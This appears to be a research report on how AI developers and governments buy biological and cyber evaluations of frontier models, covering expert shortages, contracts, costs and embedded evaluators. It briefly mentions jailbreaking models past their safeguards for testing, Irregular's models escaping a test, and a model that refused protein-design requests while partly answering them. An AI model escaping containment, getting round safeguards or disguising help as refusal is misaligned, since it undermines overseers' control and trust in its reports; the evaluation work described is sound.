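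Knowledge of weapons is much rarer. Casagrande notes that even an experienced scientist has no formal training in some parts of a weapons project, such as preparing an agent for release. Participants at the Livermore workshop said that making a usable weapon takes many skills besides growing the organism, and doubted that AI could replace all of those skills. A good virologist who graded a model's answers about the stages after growing the organism would be guessing. When Anthropic wanted to understand the most serious ways to misuse biology, Gryphon held workshops with just over 20 biosecurity experts.

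The fourth layer is skill in AI testing, and biologists who lack it can make simple mistakes. A model may answer a question incorrectly the first time and correctly the next, so Gryphon's team asked each of its several dozen questions at least ten times. The models got almost all of them right at least some of the time. A scientist who asked each question only once, as they might with a human colleague, would have underestimated what the models could answer. The team also ran some questions thousands of times on older versions of a model to see how fast its answers were improving.

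Few people combine these layers, and several groups have complained about the shortage. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), writing for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, say that AI companies without enough biosecurity expertise of their own have difficulty checking for a wide range of possible threats with no clear government guidance on which matter most. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for staff trained in both AI and biodefence. Buchanan and colleagues report a "near absence of human capital" where government and business meet. All three groups want more spending on biosecurity, which gives them some reason to stress the shortage, but none of them sells tests to AI companies.

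A virologist, a former weapons inspector and a machine-learning engineer can work as a team, so no one person needs all the expertise. Most organisations in this field combine specialists this way. The team still needs its weapons specialist, and hiring more engineers won't make up for not having one.

### The main organisations

Gryphon Scientific was one of the first biological assessors. It had advised the US government on biological safety and security for almost 20 years, and its staff included people with advanced degrees in virology and microbiology. It began working with AI developers in February 2023, after Anthropic approached it. The founders of Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, had to approach AI companies themselves. Two cases prove little, but they fit the wider pattern of cybersecurity firms seeking work from AI developers, who had to seek out biology experts themselves.

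In April 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte bought almost all of Gryphon's assets and took on its scientists, programmers and planners. Deloitte (2024) presented the purchase mainly as a way to serve federal health agencies and mentioned AI safety as one of several strengths. Deloitte was buying a respected government adviser that also tested AI models, whereas Irregular's investors were betting on a future market.

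Signature Science, a scientific consultancy owned by the nonprofit Southwest Research Institute in Texas, has a similar background. It started its AI safety service in 2023. In October 2025, Signature Science (2025) announced an agreement to develop chemical and biological tests for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models.

Signature Science's main advantage is that it has its own laboratories and people who still work in them. Its *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* advertises question-writing, red teaming and uplift trials. The firm also offers to carry out a model's laboratory instructions exactly as written, to see whether they work. An engineer can test an exploit written by a model in minutes on a computer, but testing a biological protocol requires a laboratory, reagents and a trained scientist.

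SecureBio, the nonprofit whose biologists red teamed GPT-5.5, is the most prominent specialist. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025 and combined expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, but they don't give the number of staff. All the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents.

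SecureBio is funded by a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, by AI companies that pay to license the tests, and by a contract with CAISI. SecureBio (2026) then announced a second major government contract, with the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a group led by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests, develop new ones and measure how human experts do on them.

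SecureBio also helps build safeguards, and has given developers lists of dangerous topics to remove from their models' training data. Building safeguards and assessing models require the same knowledge. Because so few people have it, a developer may end up asking the people who advised on a safeguard to help judge the model that uses it. If there were more experts, it could be easier to assign the two roles to different people.

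Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, specialises in experiments with people in real laboratories. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes an eight-week trial with 153 participants, half of whom could use AI models as well as the internet. The AI group was not significantly better at completing the full set of core tasks. Few other organisations have the laboratory space, ethical approvals and experience to repeat such a trial.

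RAND, a large research institute with a long history of defence work, contributes mostly through study design. In 2023 it worked with Gryphon on an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. More recently it led a study of how researchers run uplift trials and interviewed people who provide them, including the head of AI biosafety at Signature Science (2026). Because there are so few providers, research on the field depends on the same small group.

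Los Alamos National Laboratory, best known for designing nuclear weapons, also has a biology division and staff with security clearances. In 2024 it announced a project with OpenAI to study how AI models could help people with physical laboratory work. Government laboratories like Los Alamos are among the few places with virologists, classified threat information and powerful computers on one site. Participants at the Livermore workshop praised these laboratories as a bridge between government, industry and science. The praise is unsurprising because Livermore is one of these laboratories and hosted the discussion, but it's hard to name another type of institution with the same combination. Laboratory staff also have other duties, and an AI company can't just hire the best of them for two weeks.

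### Whether money would solve the shortage

Some of this looks like an ordinary labour shortage. Biology produces thousands of PhDs a year, many of whom struggle to find permanent research jobs. If AI developers and governments offered good salaries and steady careers, some of them would learn to test models. SecureBio's growth supports this view, since it tripled its team in a year once it had secure funding. But its new staff included engineers and policy specialists, and the increase doesn't show how many people with weapons knowledge it found.

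METR (2026) gives a more mixed answer in an account by someone who helped run Active Site's trial. The account identifies a shortage of talent, rather than cost, as the main barrier to more trials. The scarcest people are those who can organise a large study, and they don't need to know anything about weapons. Other employers already train good laboratory managers and clinical-trial coordinators, so higher pay could probably attract them. METR also warns that trials with teams of experts will be harder to staff than trials with novices.

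An AI company can't grant a security clearance, and a higher salary won't make a foreign scientist eligible for one. The company also can't create a legal job in which someone learns to make biological weapons, so it can only compete for people who learned about them in defence laboratories, weapons inspections or intelligence work. Governments decide how many of those jobs exist, and a company that hires someone from one may be taking them from a public programme.

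Government demand for these people has been erratic. Buchanan and colleagues describe a boom-and-bust cycle in White House interest over nearly 30 years and six administrations. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to former officials who spoke anonymously to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked on the subject full-time. Those filling in included a junior fellow without a clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The White House did not answer questions about the staffing changes but said its commitment to biological safety was clear.

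Such cuts may help AI companies in the short term, because experienced people become available. Over a decade they probably hurt these companies, because students deciding whether to spend years training in biodefence can see that the jobs may disappear after the next election.

Regulation could make demand steadier, as it did for penetration testing. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a government body should set standards for biological tests of AI models and certify outside evaluators, which would give evaluators a more reliable market. They point to DNA synthesis, where a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. But a market that relies on government policy is vulnerable to delays. Trump ordered a revised framework by August 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a year later that it still had not appeared.

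Money could probably end the shortage of general biologists who can test AI within a few years, and greatly ease the shortage of virologists and trial organisers. It would do much less to ease the shortage of people with weapons knowledge, because even if governments created more defensive posts now, a new graduate would need years in one to become the kind of expert Anthropic sought in 2023.

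## What developers and governments buy from outside in each domain

An AI company that needs expert work can hire the expert or pay another organisation to do it, a choice economists call the make-or-buy decision. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that firms employ people, rather than buying each task on the market, because buying has its own costs. Someone has to find a supplier, agree terms and make sure the work gets done. Those costs are much larger for testing whether a model could help someone start a pandemic than for a routine service such as window cleaning.

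An assessment is easiest to buy when the buyer can describe the task in advance and check the result, several suppliers want the job, and the work requires sharing little secret information. Cyber work usually meets these conditions better than biological work. But developers don't necessarily outsource more of it, because a large supply of hackers also makes it easier to hire some as employees.

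### What makes an assessment easy to buy

British government contracts show how a buyer describes each kind of work. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes notices of what it buys. One cyber contract is detailed enough for a security company to know roughly what to build. DSIT ordered private capture-the-flag tasks, each testing a specific skill, and a longer exercise that simulates an attack from start to finish. It also wanted scenarios for testing whether attackers could get round an AI agent's safeguards.

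Biological work can be specified too. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), a contract for chemistry tests that also supports biological uplift trials, the supplier writes questions and marking schemes and finds experts to take the tests and grade the answers. AISI promised detailed guidance for each item. A cyber contractor can hand over software that AISI runs on every new model, but this contractor has to provide people as well. AISI may need fewer of them over time, since it also asked bidders to help calibrate an automated grader, which means adjusting a program until its marks agree with an expert's.

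The highest thresholds are much harder to describe in a contract. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets the upper biological threshold at a model that could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. An assessor needs access to some of that talent to tell whether a model could replace it. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity also has unclear boundaries, but a supplier can at least try to meet it by producing a working attack on a real, well-defended system.

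The domains differ most in how easily a buyer can check the work. The buyer of a hacking challenge can follow the supplier's solution and see whether the flag appears, so a careless supplier is fairly easy to catch. A score doesn't reveal every mistake, though, as Irregular's escaped models showed. Checking the answer to a question about a failed virus culture takes a second virologist, and two good virologists may disagree about what went wrong. Sometimes only an experiment would settle it. Deloitte won the chemistry contract and expected to pass about 9% of the work to subcontractors for wet-lab studies, so the great majority of what AISI bought was probably written material and expert opinion.

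The number of bidders also suggests that cyber has a deeper market. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records four bids, through the same government purchasing system, on a contract for automated biology tests. The chemistry contract drew three bids, and Deloitte won both the biology and chemistry contracts.

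The gap between 18 cyber bidders and four biological ones exaggerates the difference in supply. The cyber contract came a year later and was worth more than ten times as much. It also covered autonomous capabilities (what a model can do without supervision), so general AI companies could bid. The winner was the British arm of Rethink Priorities, which is not a penetration testing firm but a research nonprofit better known for work on animal welfare and on how charities should set priorities. Even if half the cyber bidders had no hacking experience, though, AISI would have had about twice as many to choose from as it had for biology.

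In October 2025, AISI also paid SaferAI, a French nonprofit, to review its risk assessment methods. DSIT received one bid and justified the direct award by citing an absence of competition for technical reasons (DSIT, 2025). The contract was small, and officials may have wanted to avoid a long procedure. But the review was not specific to cyber or biology, which suggests that people who can judge a whole risk assessment may be hard to find whatever the subject.

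Secrecy raises the cost of buying from outside in both domains. If a private hacking challenge leaks, someone has to write a replacement, but replacing a leaked, realistic plan for a biological attack would not undo the damage. AISI deals with this by basing all its biological evaluation research on peaceful uses of biology. It can then employ ordinary scientific contractors without giving them a weapons scenario, but someone still has to work out how far success with harmless biology would carry over to a weapon.

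### Who tests which models

The table compares how developers and outside testers divide the work, based on their own descriptions. It covers recent models, plus Claude Opus 4, whose biological assessment shows the division unusually clearly.

| Developer and model | Cyber work by outsiders | Biological work by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI ran hacking tasks and compared the model's speed with an expert's | SecureBio wrote and ran tests, questioned the model and judged its answers |
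| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Irregular ran its own challenges on GPT-6 Astra; AISI ran both models on a simulated network | SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra; two pandemic scientists questioned it and judged its answers |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic used Irregular's difficulty scale | Sepal AI and Mercor supplied participants; Deloitte graded their work |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic reports results from its own internal tests | Outside reviewers judged Anthropic's conclusion about the risk |
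| Google, Gemini models | Irregular has tested Google's models | Google has cited SecureBio's tests |

SecureBio and Irregular both bring their own tests, run them and interpret the scores. The two domains differ more clearly in the rest of the biology column, where developers buy participants, graders and opinions separately. Google's entries need some caution, since a developer can license SecureBio's questions and run them itself. A citation in a safety document doesn't prove that a SecureBio biologist questioned the model.

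Anthropic's cyber testing also complicates the idea that developers outsource testing when experts are plentiful. Its cyber results for Mythos 5.1 come from an internal suite that includes ExploitGym and tests on the Firefox browser. The model's card cites outside testing by METR, but only on whether the model could speed up AI research. The next card also has a METR section, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

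Anthropic probably keeps so much cyber work in-house because it needs hackers anyway. Much of the software they test models on is free to download, and between model releases they can protect the company's own network. A former weapons inspector would have less to do then. A company that needs one for a few weeks per model is better off with a contract than a permanent hire, even when the contract is awkward to write and the result is hard to check.

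### Two biological assessments

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how little new expert time a biological test can involve. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three scientists questioned the models for a total of 22 hours, or a little over seven hours each on average. They had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in subjects that included viruses of the nervous system, immunity, gut bacteria and the evolution of viruses.

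Most of the expertise OpenAI received that week was already built into SecureBio's tests. Four of them were sets of questions, one of which covers biology that only a handful of specialists in the world know. Two more gave the model computer-based tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot or using other AI tools to design proteins. Another used 542 prompts to test whether the model could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Biologists had spent far longer than 22 hours writing the tests, but SecureBio could reuse their work at little extra cost.

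Stored expertise still needs people to interpret it. In the protein-design test, the model often said it couldn't help and then offered a harmless-sounding alternative. On one of the nine tasks it said this in every run, yet its alternatives often met many of the criteria for the original request. A program that only counted refusals would have classified the model as cautious, but SecureBio's staff knew enough biology to see that it had partly answered the question.

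The access OpenAI provided also limited what these experts could find out. OpenAI had switched off its separate biological filters, but the model was still trained to refuse some questions. Two of the three scientists asked about their own areas of virology, where their opinion was most valuable, and the model refused so often that they had difficulty judging the limits of its knowledge. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol a couple of months later, OpenAI supplied a railfree version for the manual questioning. OpenAI also suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its own methods.

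SecureBio also had to economise on human baselines. Its experts often answered only some of the questions in a test, and it had human results for only three of the nine protein-design tasks. One specialist beat the model on the test of rare knowledge, but had answered just two questions, both in their own field. Getting every expert to answer every question would cost more and wouldn't help much, because comparing the model with a virologist who is guessing about plant genetics reveals little about how good the model is.

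Anthropic used outside firms in a 2025 trial of how far Claude Opus 4 would help people plan to acquire a biological weapon, according to the Claude 4 system card. Sepal AI and Mercor, which recruit skilled people for AI developers, supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded their plans. In this written exercise, participants had up to two days to produce a plan. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. On average, participants with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

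The trial needed many participants who weren't weapons experts and were largely interchangeable, and recruitment companies are good at finding such people. The graders mattered more because everyone's score depended on them. If they had given too much credit for a step that sounds clever but wouldn't work, both groups' scores would have been wrong, and so would the uplift estimate.

Separating the two jobs also saved expert time. Ten people writing for two days do 20 days of work, but a qualified grader could perhaps read their ten documents in a couple of days. Deloitte was an obvious choice of grader because it had taken on Gryphon's scientists the year before. The drawback is that a grader who sees only the finished plan can't see where people got stuck or whether they noticed when the model was wrong, whereas SecureBio's scientists could follow up a suspicious answer straight away.

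### A cyber assessment for comparison

The closest cyber equivalent to SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 is Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. Both organisations brought tests that specialists had already written.

The two domains differ in how outside evaluators compare one model with the next. Irregular could count how many challenges Astra and its predecessor each solved. SecureBio had comparable numbers for its automated tests, but its scientists also had to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 by talking with them, and the models' different safeguards made this difficult. Irregular can repeat its comparison next year with different staff, but if SecureBio replaced its three scientists, it couldn't be sure whether a different opinion was due to the new model or the change in staff.

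Cyber assessors depend on individual judgement once a model starts finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI used its own specialists to supervise and check Astra's attack on the web browser. An outside firm could have done this, but OpenAI would have had to share an unreleased model, a working attack on widely used software and its own security staff's notes. Cyber work at that level starts to resemble biological work, because few people are qualified to do it and it involves a lot of sensitive information.

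Hacking skills are also useful in biological assessment. In 2024 AISI gave a contract worth nearly £500,000 to Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. PublicTechnology reported that the company would help the institute understand new attacks on AI systems and ways to stop them, and mentioned chemical weapons among the misuses that concerned AISI. A hacker can get a model to ignore its safeguards without understanding the chemistry it then explains, so AISI could hire a security company for that step and have a chemist assess the answers.

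### What governments buy

Governments also choose between making and buying evaluations, but they can give their own staff security clearances. Britain's AISI has built cyber ranges and tested models on them under its own name, and has also bought tests from contractors. In October 2024 it hired Smarter Society to run a £2.3 million fund for outside evaluations. AISI described these evaluations as programs that assess dangerous capabilities, and wanted to "massively increase" the number it had (AISI, 2025). A fund like this suits work that many small suppliers can do separately, and the institute can try out each program before relying on it.

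The European Union has bought outside help on a larger scale to check whether developers comply with the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender split the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks, including CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. The five risk lots include much the same services, such as risk-modelling workshops, private tests, and red teaming or uplift trials when the Commission needs them. On paper, then, the Commission treats cyber and biological assessment as equally easy to buy.

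The winners of the CBRN lot had to combine several specialities. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, leads the group and contributes red teaming. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists five other organisations: SecureBio assesses biological threats, Nemesys Insights covers all four types of weapon, SaferAI models risk, GovAI works out how an attack might happen, and Equistamp engineers the tests. Only two of the six are there mainly for their knowledge of weapons or biology. This fits the general pattern in biological assessment, where a little rare knowledge needs a lot of more ordinary work to support it.

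Biology isn't the only domain with a consortium led by AI specialists. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation. The lot on sociotechnical risks covers harms that come from how people and institutions use AI. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names a policy consultancy as that lot's leader, with research organisations and academics as partners. The Commission seems to be buying the ability to organise an assessment as much as knowledge of the subject.

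The Commission's staff may be better placed to check cyber work than biology work. Its AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, and most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, took these figures from a reply by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos. That question gave Virkkunen reason to stress cybersecurity, and her reply doesn't show that the unit lacks biologists. But if it has only a few, it will have to rely more on SecureBio's opinion of a biology test than on a contractor's opinion of a hacking test.

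The EU also promised, in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to increase its own capacity to evaluate advanced models before release, including in cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand access to models where necessary. It needs skilled staff to make use of that access, so the power is probably more useful at first in cyber, where the office already has some of the people it needs.

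In the United States, CAISI has hired outside specialists for biology. It has a contract with SecureBio and a basic ordering agreement with Signature Science. The agreement sets the terms in advance and lets CAISI order work later, up to a total of $3 million. IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA* describes the firm's chemical and biological threat experts as probing models, correcting bad science and flagging answers that could help someone do harm and would be hard to find elsewhere. A basic ordering agreement suits an agency that knows it will need expert judgement but doesn't yet know how much or for which models.

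### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026, developers were also buying independent evaluation. A company may be able to test its own model and still want an outsider to do it, because the public has little reason to accept the company's word. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consultancy would evaluate and red team its models, check their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test their safeguards. The evaluators would work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years.

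Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership and had already worked with governments and AI developers. Under DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), it helped AISI describe how attackers might defeat a model's defences, and developers' documents list it among the chemical and biological testers. Accenture is large enough to recruit security staff and engineers quickly, but for weapons specialists it would have to approach the same few people as everyone else.

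On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The team has six members (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), and the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

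Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and who don't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Both requirements are reasonable, but few candidates meet both, and a biological assessment also needs people who know about pathogens or weapons. Anthropic doesn't fully meet its own standard of independence yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the company is paying Accenture for the work, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. A consultancy with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but a small nonprofit with a few paying developers might not be able to.

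An evaluator placed inside Anthropic can read documents that the company would never send to a contractor, but secrecy still limits what the evaluator can publish. METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

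A company's internal report on biological capabilities would probably need redactions for both trade secrets and information hazards. An outside reader could dispute the trade-secret redactions and ask a regulator to review them. The information-hazard redactions are harder to challenge, because anyone who argued publicly that a passage was safe to print would have to discuss its contents.

OpenAI began a similar pilot on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They will look at alignment, safeguards and the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, none of which requires a virologist. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If these rules excluded an expert in security or machine learning, OpenAI could find another. Excluding an expert in biological weapons might leave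 it without one, because the same few people advise developers, build safeguards and test the results.

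## What assessments cost in money, time and scarce staff

In an assessment, experts usually spend most of their time building the test, which can then be used on many models. The cost per model therefore depends on how long the test stays useful as well as on what the experts charge. Assessments also take time, which developers have little of before a release, and some experts are too busy to take on the work.

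### A simple cost model

A short formula gives the cost of testing one model:

cost per model tested = F/n + v

F is the cost of building the test, n is the number of models it serves before it becomes outdated, and v is the cost of each use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company builds a cyber range for €900,000, uses it to test six models, and spends €20,000 on computing and staff for each test. Each model's share of the building cost is €150,000, so testing one model costs €170,000. Suppose a laboratory uplift trial also costs €900,000, but the company repeats the whole trial for every new model. Testing one model then costs the full €900,000, more than five times as much.

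This illustration compares a piece of software with an experiment on people, and the type of evidence affects the cost at least as much as the domain does. Once SecureBio's virologists have written the questions for a biological knowledge test, a program can put them to a new model for little more than the price of the computing. A cyber uplift trial would need new volunteers each time, just like the laboratory trial.

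Biological assessments still tend to cost more than cyber ones because checking a model's practical advice takes a laboratory. AISI's median cost for running GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range was only $168. Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) covers the same result.

Few organisations publish what their tests cost. One of the organisers of Active Site's laboratory trial, writing for METR, gives costs for that trial and for two sets of biology questions. The two sets are SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and the broader LAB-Bench, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. The last column divides each cost by the size of the project.

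| Project | Cost | Size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million (estimate) | 322 questions | About $1,240 per question |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | More than 2,400 questions | About $1,200 per question |
| Active Site's trial | $1.9 million | 153 participants | About $12,400 per participant |

The average costs for the two question sets are close. They cover whole projects, probably including planning and checking, so they don't show what a scientist earned for writing one question. The trial cost less than the larger question set, so a trial isn't always more expensive to build.

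The question sets are cheaper to reuse, but the organiser points out that models beat most of them within months. If the Virology Capabilities Test cost $400,000 to build and $1,000 to run on each model, the average cost per model would be $41,000 over ten models and $201,000 over two.

How long a test stays useful also depends on what the developer uses it for. Models already score far above virologists on SecureBio's test, so a developer can no longer use it to show that a model knows less than an expert. But Astra got little more than half the questions right, so a developer can still use the test to check whether the next model is better.

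Cyber tests also become less useful as models improve. Meserole told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, and that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used benchmark. If the hypothetical €900,000 cyber range lasted for only two models, the cost per model would rise from €170,000 to €470,000. A large supply of hackers makes a replacement easier to build, but doesn't eliminate its cost.

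### What the people cost

Penetration testers who sell to the British government often publish their prices. Blaze Infosec's *How much does penetration testing cost in the UK?* gives a typical rate of about £1,031 a day, based on public records for 29 suppliers. Blaze sells these tests and warns readers about cheap competitors, but other price lists are consistent with its figure. QinetiQ (2024), a British defence company, listed £1,112 a day for a testing team member and £1,287 for a team leader in the year to March 2026.

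More demanding work costs more. Blaze puts a red-team exercise, in which testers imitate a real attacker over several weeks, at £30,000 to £80,000 or more, and says specialist or urgent work can exceed £2,000 a day. At roughly €1,200 a day, the €900,000 for the invented cyber range would pay for 750 days of work, or about seven months for five people. At twice that rate, it would pay for about three and a half months.

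Two price lists from one security company show how this market has responded to AI. In Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2024), part of the government's online catalogue of technology services, the company charged £1,000 a day for a standard penetration test and listed no AI testing. By January 2026, according to Digital Marketplace's *G Cloud 14* (2026), it charged £1,200 for the standard test and had added AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more. AI penetration testing usually means attacking a customer's AI system, which is a different job from measuring whether a model can hack.

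There is no comparable price list for biological assessors, so job advertisements are the best guide to what they cost. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* offers $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus shares. Candidates need at least eight years of technical experience with CBRN threats, and OpenAI wants strong experience of running operations or programmes. The specialist will plan tests, judge other people's findings, and manage a scheme that pays outside researchers for reporting weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards.

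Inference Jobs' *Biosecurity Jobs* lists a biological safety scientist at Anthropic at $300,000 to $320,000 and an investigator of CBRN and explosive threats there at $230,000 to $290,000. RAND offers $170,900 to $267,100 for an expert on a fixed-term biosecurity post. Spectrum Labs, a smaller commercial firm, offers $150,000 to $178,000 for red teaming AI models in its listing *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* (2026).

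Nonprofits pay less than AI developers. SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* role starts at $70,000 to $115,000, and its *Metagenomics Scientist* role, a job in pathogen detection, starts at $130,000 to $150,000. A SecureBio scientist could roughly double that salary by moving to Anthropic. SecureBio can offer independence and a public mission, but every large pay rise at a developer makes SecureBio's staff harder to keep.

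Cyber salaries are harder to compare. Median pay for US information security analysts was about $125,000 in 2024, but most of them do defensive work, and a developer would surely pay its best hackers far more. Penetration testers' day rates overstate their salaries because they also cover the employer's overheads, profit and unbooked days. These figures are too weak to show that biologists cost more than equally skilled hackers.

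The scarcest biological work can be cheap. Even at the top of Anthropic's advertised pay range, which comes to less than $180 an hour, the 22 hours that SecureBio's three scientists spent on GPT-5.5 would cost under $4,000 before overheads. A developer could easily pay ten times that, but would struggle to find three scientists with the right expertise who are free in the week when the model is ready.

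Governments face the same difficulty with less money. In 2026, the AI Security Institute offered most candidates for its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* role between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £70,395 of the £145,000 is a technical allowance, which nearly doubles the basic salary to attract people who understand both machine learning and biology. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $189,000, which is within OpenAI's range but far below Anthropic's.

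The scientist also has to pass Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance that typically requires around ten years' UK residence. The institute will sponsor candidates without clearance, but the residence rule excludes many good scientists who have recently moved to Britain.

### Two European contracts of similar size

The European Commission's tender allows a nearly like-for-like comparison, because one buyer wanted similar services in both domains. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), an online forum post by someone who works in procurement support, lists €1.8 million for all CBRN risks and €2 million for cyber offence. The other four lots bring the total to €9.08 million, which matches the Commission's advance announcement as described in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

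The budgets may have changed slightly before bidding began. In its contract notice of 10 July 2025, the European Commission estimated a total of €9.33 million, €250,000 more than before. The cyber lot would be a quarter larger than the CBRN lot if it received the whole increase, and slightly smaller if the CBRN lot received it. Either way, the Commission planned to spend similar amounts on the two lots.

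The Commission will probably get different evidence for the money. The CBRN budget has to cover four kinds of weapon for three years. An equal split, which the Commission doesn't require, would leave €150,000 a year for biology, less than Anthropic offers one biological safety scientist. That money would have to pay for a share of the workshops, private tests and regular briefings the Commission wants, as well as any experts it needs at short notice.

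The Commission saves money by reusing existing work. SecureBio will fit its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's assessment system, so the EU doesn't have to pay for another set of 322 questions. Reuse spreads the cost of building the test over more models, which reduces each buyer's share. New tests to fill gaps in the existing ones will add costs, as will finding experts to provide human baselines.

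The CBRN budget given in the forum post is too small for a large uplift trial. At $1.15 to the euro, a trial at Active Site's price would cost about €1.65 million, more than nine-tenths of the whole budget. Any uplift trial it funded would have to be much smaller or use written tasks instead of laboratory work.

The cyber money should go further. At €1,200 a day, €2 million would buy nearly 1,700 days of penetration testers' time, or between seven and eight years for one person. A team could spend much of that time building software environments that can be reused to test later models. The contract includes other work, and the specialists may charge more, but this budget could plausibly produce a realistic test of a whole attack.

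The winning cyber consortium can also find extra staff more easily than the CBRN group. Capgemini, a French consultancy with more than 410,000 employees, leads the consortium with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory (Capgemini, 2026). *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to standardise tests of models' ability to find software flaws and carry out attacks. Most of Capgemini's employees have never attacked a network, but if the Commission wanted three more security testers for a month, the company could probably move them from other projects. The CBRN group would struggle to find three more people who understand biological weapons.

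SamuelK complains that AI contracts often go to standard consultancies that are good at paperwork but know little about AI safety. He had a reason to be critical, because he was encouraging AI safety groups to bid with his company's help. His complaint is still a useful warning about the cyber lot, because even a buyer with plenty of bidders can choose one with the wrong skills.

### Why large trials are slow

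Active Site's organiser considers money a smaller obstacle to more trials than staff, because AI companies could share the bill or governments could pay it. The Frontier Model Forum's finances support this view. The forum, which has six large companies as members, had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations by June 2026, according to Meserole. That would pay for about five trials at Active Site's price.

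Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year. They had to design and test laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit 153 people before the eight weeks of experiments could begin. Future teams will also have to teach beginners to use each new model and search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice, which takes a biologist to recognise.

The account may stress talent over money partly because Active Site, the organiser, was recruiting. It praises Active Site, mentions its vacancies and includes a hope that it will find excellent staff. But the argument doesn't depend on Active Site's interests, because OpenAI also advertised for someone with operational experience on top of eight years with CBRN threats, and few people will have both.

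Thorough trials can also take many weeks, whereas AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. A developer that waited for its own trial would lose sales and perhaps customers. If a delay cost a hypothetical $10 million a week, waiting eight weeks would cost $80 million, about 40 times the price of Active Site's trial.

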